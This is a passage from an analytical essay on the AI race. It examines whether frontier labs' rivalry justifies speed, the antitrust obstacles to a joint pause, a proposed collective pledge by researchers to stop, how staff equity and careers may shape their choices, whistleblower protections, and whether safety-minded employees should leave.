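No company paused after the 2023 letter, which supports the claim that rivals will carry on. But how fast rivals go depends partly on what other companies do. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces other companies to race as well. If so, a company that cites its rivals' speed as a reason for its own is citing something it partly caused. Carlsmith similarly argues that in assurance games, announcing that the other side is sure to defect can make it defect.

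Whether a developer that pauses is overtaken depends on the length of the pause and the size of its lead. In May 2026, a commenter on LessWrong estimated from benchmark scores that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leading model. On those figures, the leader would stay in front after a six-week pause but not after a year-long one. The risk of being overtaken is therefore a good argument against a long unilateral pause, but a poor one against a pause shorter than the lead.

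Felstead notes that if each company thinks it is the most careful, each will conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right, so outsiders should give little weight to a company's own opinion of its relative safety. Even if one developer is more careful than its rivals, the difference in risk might be small. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if the more careful country wins the race and 60% if the other does, so the careful country's victory removes only a sixth of the danger.

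Amodei defends being at the front with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they rejected know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on independent evaluators is some evidence that this works, although thezvi says neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and says a company can still influence others from behind, but less powerfully. Nobody has shown whether the benefit to safety outweighs the harm from acceleration, and the people who judge that it does mostly work at the companies concerned.

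Even if all four premises are true, they justify only as much speed as a company needs to stay near the front. They give no reason to oppose a joint slowdown, because nobody worse would take the lead if all the developers slowed down together. A researcher who uses this argument and also opposes a joint slowdown must have some other reason for opposing it.

Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because AI has great benefits and he believes that companies can build it safely. If everyone stopped, only the first reason would go away. This is why thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The same question would be useful in a survey of company staff, since it would distinguish people who would stop if their rivals did from people who wouldn't want to stop even then.

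### Antitrust law

Antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they trusted one another completely. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat agreements to restrict output as illegal whatever the reason. A joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

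*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of a joint pause, and Felstead assesses their antitrust risk:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself under public pressure | Little |
| Companies agree to pause under certain conditions | High |
| Each company has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but substantial |
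| The law requires companies to pause | Largely disappears |

Without a new law, the legally safest kind of pause would also do the least to address competition. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause trustworthy, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Arguing that the pause protects the public may not work as an antitrust defense. An association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and the court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing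 Agreements*.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss joint limits. The antitrust risk is a credible reason not to sign a pact with rivals, but it doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself or asking Congress for a law that applies to everyone.

### A pledge by researchers to stop together

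Individual researchers face a version of the same game. One person who stops working on AI capabilities may lose their career and hardly slow the company down. The May 2026 proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* describes a pledge to stop that is meant to remove the risk of acting alone. The pledge would take effect only once at least N employees at every frontier AI company had signed, and it would last at least K months. The proposal leaves both numbers open.

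Suppose N is 100. If 500 people signed at Anthropic and 300 at OpenAI, but only 60 at DeepSeek, nobody would have to stop. Signers would therefore give up little until enough others had joined, but whether anyone had to stop would depend on the least willing company. The list includes xAI and two Chinese companies, so the condition would be very hard to meet.

A website would check where signers worked and keep their names secret until the condition was met. Until then, it would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the companies. People who had to stop could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. But nothing would force them to keep the promise, and once the names became public, each person would again have to trust the others to stop.

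The planned first step was a survey that would have asked company staff whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why. It would have measured conditional support directly, but it seems to have produced no results. The original post leaves several problems unsolved, such as how to confirm where people work without alerting their employers. Its author also said they couldn't lead the project.

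One commenter doubted that a walkout would achieve much, because progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that staff might not have much longer to make a major impact. A walkout will slow the companies down less as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

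## Profit, pay, careers and the fear of missing out

A researcher who would like the whole industry to slow down may keep working because rivals won't stop. The same researcher may also own shares worth millions, find the work fascinating and want to be present when something historic happens. These are at least four different motives, and different evidence would reveal each one, though commentators often call them all "incentives".

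| Motive | What it means | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Company profit | Leaders develop AI quickly because that earns the company more | Managers reject a safety delay after seeing what it would cost in sales |
| Personal pay and equity | An employee stays, or stays quiet, to earn or protect money | Staff leave or speak out more often once they can sell their shares |
| Career, status and curiosity | An employee wants absorbing work and recognition for it | Researchers accept less money for better computers or more prestige |
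| Fear of missing out | Leaders fear losing a market, or a person fears missing wealth, influence or a historic moment | People hurry or stay on after hearing that others are close to success, although their own prospects haven't changed |

Equity here means shares in the company, or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees usually earn it gradually, and it "vests" when they have worked long enough to keep it.

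A company's desire for profit is easy to confuse with its fear of missing out. Leaders who cared only about profit would slow down if doing so made more money, but leaders who feared leaving a market to a rival might keep spending even when they expected to lose money.

An Anthropic engineer who stayed in her job through the autumn of 2026 could have had any of these motives, or several. She could also have stayed because she thought her work made AI safer. We can't infer her reasons from the fact that she stayed.

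### What companies stand to gain or lose

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The company has also committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments will be spread over many years and revenue may keep growing, but Anthropic needs that growth to meet them. A long slowdown would therefore cost Anthropic much more now than it would have two years ago.

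Anthropic's leaders described their fear of losing the market in the prospectus for the company's first public share sale. As thezvi reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the business plan centers on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. The company also ruled out most kinds of pacing AI development unless the whole industry took part. But companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning is better evidence of the pressure on Anthropic than of what its leaders were thinking.

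Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic team leaders who publicly supported Jacob Coxon, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, financial pressure came up in 10 of 25 transcripts as a reason companies would release powerful models rather than keep them private. A start-up founder said that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so must show investors growing revenue. Only three participants named the conflict between commercial incentives and safety as a risk of automating AI research.

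These are opinions about why companies act, some of them from people who have never worked at one. Analysts often have to guess at companies' motives too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) considers which kinds of safety research would serve a company's interests, partly because companies don't publish everything they do. A footnote adds that the values of staff or leaders might lead to more safety research than those interests would predict. This is a reasonable way to forecast what companies will do, but it assumes the motive rather than measuring it.

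Investors may also fear missing out. The Korea Times quotes Lukas Muehlbauer, an associate at the research firm IPOX, who thought some of the demand for Anthropic's shares might come from people "not wanting to miss out" on a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. This too was a guess, but if he is right, that fear helps fund the AI race.

### How much money staff could lose by leaving

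Pay at these companies is very high even for the technology industry. OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee, about 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Sabah's *OpenAI’de her çalışana 1.5 milyon dolar*. Meta offered some top researchers packages worth $300 million, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*.

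Employees have been able to turn much of this into cash. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of about $11 million each, and around 75 sold the maximum of $30 million. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). That August, OpenAI bought back roughly another $7 billion of employees' shares (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*).

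Anthropic employees who sell their shares early can miss large gains, which gives colleagues who see this happen a reason to fear leaving too soon. In May 2025, the company offered to buy up to $2 million of shares from each eligible employee at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026, staff and other selected holders sold shares for $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of public trading, 19 November, so someone who sold $1 million of shares in April missed a gain of about $2.75 million.

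Only some of this wealth ties people to their jobs. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which $73 billion had vested, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). The other $46 billion or so generally depended on employees staying at the company. That would average nearly $9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, but the average is misleading because a few people hold enormous stakes. The chief financial officer received 14 million options in 2024, worth roughly $1 billion at the price range set before the listing.

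People keep vested equity if they resign, so it gives them a reason to want a high share price wherever they work. A former employee who criticises the company may have the same financial interest in its success as a colleague who stayed.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how its equity is divided among staff, but Khaleej Times cites estimates from two private firms. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 598 non-founder employees hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former staff hold at least $1 million each in vested equity. Both firms used models, and Reuters could not verify either number. Not all of these people do research, since Anthropic also offered equity to an administrative assistant. The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price.

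Sums this large probably influence some people, but their size doesn't show how much. Despite their stakes in the company, Anthropic's staff signed the July statement at a higher rate than staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That is only weak evidence that money didn't influence them, though, because Anthropic endorsed the statement and signing it didn't threaten anyone's shares.

The rules on selling shares could provide a better test. Anthropic staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. If unusually many researchers then leave or start criticising the company, and those with the most newly available money do so most often, that would suggest that equity had been holding them back. Some would leave to retire or start companies, so it would also matter what they did next. Nobody seems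 to have published a study of this, even for OpenAI, where the 2025 sale was the first chance to sell for many employees who joined after the launch of ChatGPT.

When Coxon resigned, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that earlier safety critics had left after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". That may well be true, but it doesn't show that they were waiting for the money.

Wanting money also isn't always selfish. Some of the OpenAI staff who sold shares in 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and give the donor a tax deduction. Someone who plans to give away $20 million has almost the same reason to wait for it as someone who plans to spend it on themselves.

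### Curiosity, status and a place in history

In an open letter to company staff published by Transformer, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the most influential researchers in deep learning, admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue research he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic danger was remote and that other people would fix it. He was a professor during those years and had no equity in a frontier AI company to protect. His case suggests that love of the work alone can lead a researcher to play down risks, although he was describing his past motives after changing his mind.

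Much less is known about company researchers. Field and colleagues began their interviews by asking "What is your motivation?", but their paper doesn't report the answers. One former company researcher did describe seeing from the inside how quickly AI improved and how many sceptical arguments turned out to be false. An experience like that could make researchers reluctant to leave before they see what happens next.

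Automated AI research may make this feeling stronger. Six participants worried about people losing their jobs or their relevance, and a professor in China predicted that the companies would need far fewer researchers. A young scientist who believes this may think the next two or three years are the last in which a human can make an important discovery about AI. That gives them reason both to join a company at once and to want everyone to slow down.

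No recent survey appears to ask AI researchers why they chose a frontier AI company over a university. We can't infer the reason from their choices alone, because the companies offer more pay, more computing power and earlier access to new models together. A survey could separate these motives by asking people to choose between hypothetical jobs. For example, one job could be at a university, with a $300,000 salary and a frontier company's computing power, and the other at a company, with a $1.5 million salary and a university's computing power. If most people preferred the university job, computing power would evidently matter more to them than pay. Adding a job on a safety team with less pay and less computing power would show how much they would give up to work on safety.

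The best-known accounts of why staff stay come from Coxon, who gave more than one explanation. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he thought people at Anthropic kept racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also told Time about "almost resignation" among colleagues who assumed the race would happen anyway and tried to make their own part of it safe. Such colleagues may not be motivated by greed, ambition or fear of missing out. However, Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and was describing other people's motives.

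### Why it is so hard to find out

People's answers about their own motives are unreliable, even when they are honest. Few employees would tell an interviewer that they build dangerous technology for the money, and many who do it partly for the money may not know that. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes had "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. An employee who had accepted that justification would sincerely give rivals as the reason for staying, even if owning shares had made them more willing to accept it.

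Self-selection can produce the same pattern without anyone fooling themselves. Imagine 100 researchers, half of whom think it is right to build frontier AI. If 40 of those 50 join a company and only 10 of the others do, 80% of the company's researchers will approve of its work, even though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider might still conclude that high pay had changed their opinions. To tell the difference, a survey team would have to question people before they took the job and again a few years later.

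Speaking frankly can also cost researchers money, and for some years OpenAI's exit agreements raised that cost. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so, and it released former employees from the agreements.

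In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the AI dangers the signatories feared weren't illegal.

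Speaking has become safer since then. A California law in force since January 2026 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. All four serving OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter withheld their names, whereas most signers of the July 2026 statement gave theirs. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI was the main target of the letter and helped write the statement. Coxon's case is stronger evidence, because he publicly accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly in September and still held its shares in November.

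Despite the law and the end of the old agreements, employees who resign still forfeit unvested equity, and harsh public critics may still struggle to get their next job. The pressure exists outside the companies too. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoided the subject of self-improving AI for fear of losing funding. As long as staff have something to lose by speaking out, their silence is poor evidence that they are content, or that money keeps them quiet.

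### Do people have selfish reasons to want a slowdown?

The best-known accusation of this kind came from David Sacks, who called Dario Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture." Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" that he said was hurting start-ups.

Safety rules could, in principle, benefit the leading AI companies. If safety tests and reports cost each developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. If the start-up gave up, Anthropic would have one fewer competitor. A rule that slowed every company equally could also help the leader, because the others would need longer to catch up.

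Amodei responded to the 2025 accusation by saying that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. Such an exemption removes most of the problem in the example, but it doesn't help a start-up that grows large enough to threaten the leaders and then has to meet all the requirements at once.

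Amodei's November plan also includes measures that are hard to explain as an attack on small companies. Making developers wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor would mostly restrict Anthropic and its biggest rivals. Outside evaluators would also see Anthropic's own mistakes. Sacks' accusation would look much more plausible if the company later supported the paperwork but fought the waiting period. So far, his evidence is about who might gain, like that of critics who point to the companies' share prices.

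Coxon accuses the companies of nearly the opposite. At Stanford in November, he said they want to go as fast as possible but give "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees don't leave in large numbers, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Sacks' theory implies that Anthropic wants the rules, while Coxon's implies that it would be dismayed to get rules that worked. A company could want both a reputation for caution and rules that are easy for it to follow but burden its rivals. Still, the two theories predict different behaviour when a law that would actually limit the speed of development comes up for a vote.

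Some people suspect that talk of extinction is marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Coxon denied this in his resignation post, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", having left two months before any of his equity vested. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't fit the theory very well either. It was the company's best opportunity to impress investors, but thezvi found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. But company lawyers may simply have preferred dull language.

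Individuals who call for caution can also benefit. Bengio was recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, was about to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and would have more work if governments required independent checks. Coxon became famous. None of them hid these connections, and all three could probably have earned more at a frontier AI company.

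When an interviewer at Stanford asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was blood money. He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. Critics can fairly call this inconsistent, but a slowdown would probably make those shares less valuable, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. Someone with a financial motive doesn't necessarily hold the opinion that would make them the most money.

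People's motives matter most when we have to take their word for something, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is, and much less when we can check their argument ourselves. Even if Sacks is right about why Amodei wants a waiting period, it could still be a good idea.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In his letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio asked company staff who put safety first to leave. He thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their company's main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the claims that the United States must build self-improving AI before China and that each company must build it before its rivals, because he thinks no country or company is ready to do so safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. Staff who left could work for organisations without shareholders, such as his own.

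Bengio concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. A safety researcher at Anthropic can study a model months before the public sees it and object before its release.

Researchers who stay at AI companies usually defend the choice by saying that a less careful person would take their job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped between this concern and the fear that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

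The strength of the defence depends on the job. Suppose a safety researcher's replacement would do 80% as much useful work. If the researcher leaves, the company's safety effort loses only the other 20%, which the researcher might easily make up for elsewhere. Leaving is much more harmful if no replacement comes close. The reasoning is reversed for people who make models more capable, as Coxon did by working on pretraining. An easily replaced engineer does little harm by staying, but a brilliant one speeds up the whole company, so the defence is weakest for the people who are hardest to replace.

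The case for leaving changes again if many people leave together, which is what Bengio wants. A company could not quickly replace half its safety team. The departures would slow the company down if its leaders refused to release models without proper safety work, but would make AI more dangerous if they released the models anyway. People who disagree about leaving may therefore be disagreeing about how their employer would behave under pressure.

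Staff may also have the most influence while they can still threaten to leave. If Coxon is right that the companies talk about slowing down in order to prevent an exodus, then the threat of one already affects what they say. Employees can no longer make that threat once they resign, but those who would never resign can't make it either, so this argument for staying works only for people who have decided what would make them leave.

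Benton left for a different reason than Bengio did. He thinks political support for restraint is unlikely while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building, and he expects to do more to change that at METR than at Anthropic. He would consider it a success just to keep AI progress at its present pace. His approach also depends on the companies, because evaluators can only check what the companies let them see.

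The effect of public resignations is hard to judge. Coxon's departure may have prompted Amodei's first call for slower development, an essay published within days of it. But the essay also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, the staff statement and months of argument inside the companies, and Amodei may already have been writing it when Coxon left. Coxon said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back.
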